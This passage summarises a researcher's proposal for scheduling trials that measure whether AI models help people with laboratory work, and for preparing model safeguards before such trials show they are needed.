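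The researcher's proposal to run large trials twice a year, with quicker tests in between, is probably the best available compromise, but the trial results would always be somewhat old. If a trial takes four months from start to publication and the next results come six months later, developers will be using evidence about models that are four to ten months old. Two trials with two models each would also provide only four comparisons a year between written tests and laboratory work.

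A permanent trial could shorten the delay. The researcher suggests that if developers needed constant evidence, organizers could keep recruiting participants and observe how they perform as new models come out. The organizers would have to separate the effect of a better model from changes in the participants or the laboratory. The simplest way would be to keep a comparison group without AI throughout the trial.

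Waiting several months between trials is acceptable only if developers can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has a much stronger reason to complete the trial before releasing it. For other models, the researcher thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time.

The researcher also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, since they can take months to develop. A developer with working safeguards could turn them on whenever a proxy's failure left the danger unclear, then relax them if a better trial was reassuring. In the meantime, the safeguards would block some legitimate scientific questions, and the researcher expects this drawback to grow as models become more useful to scientists.
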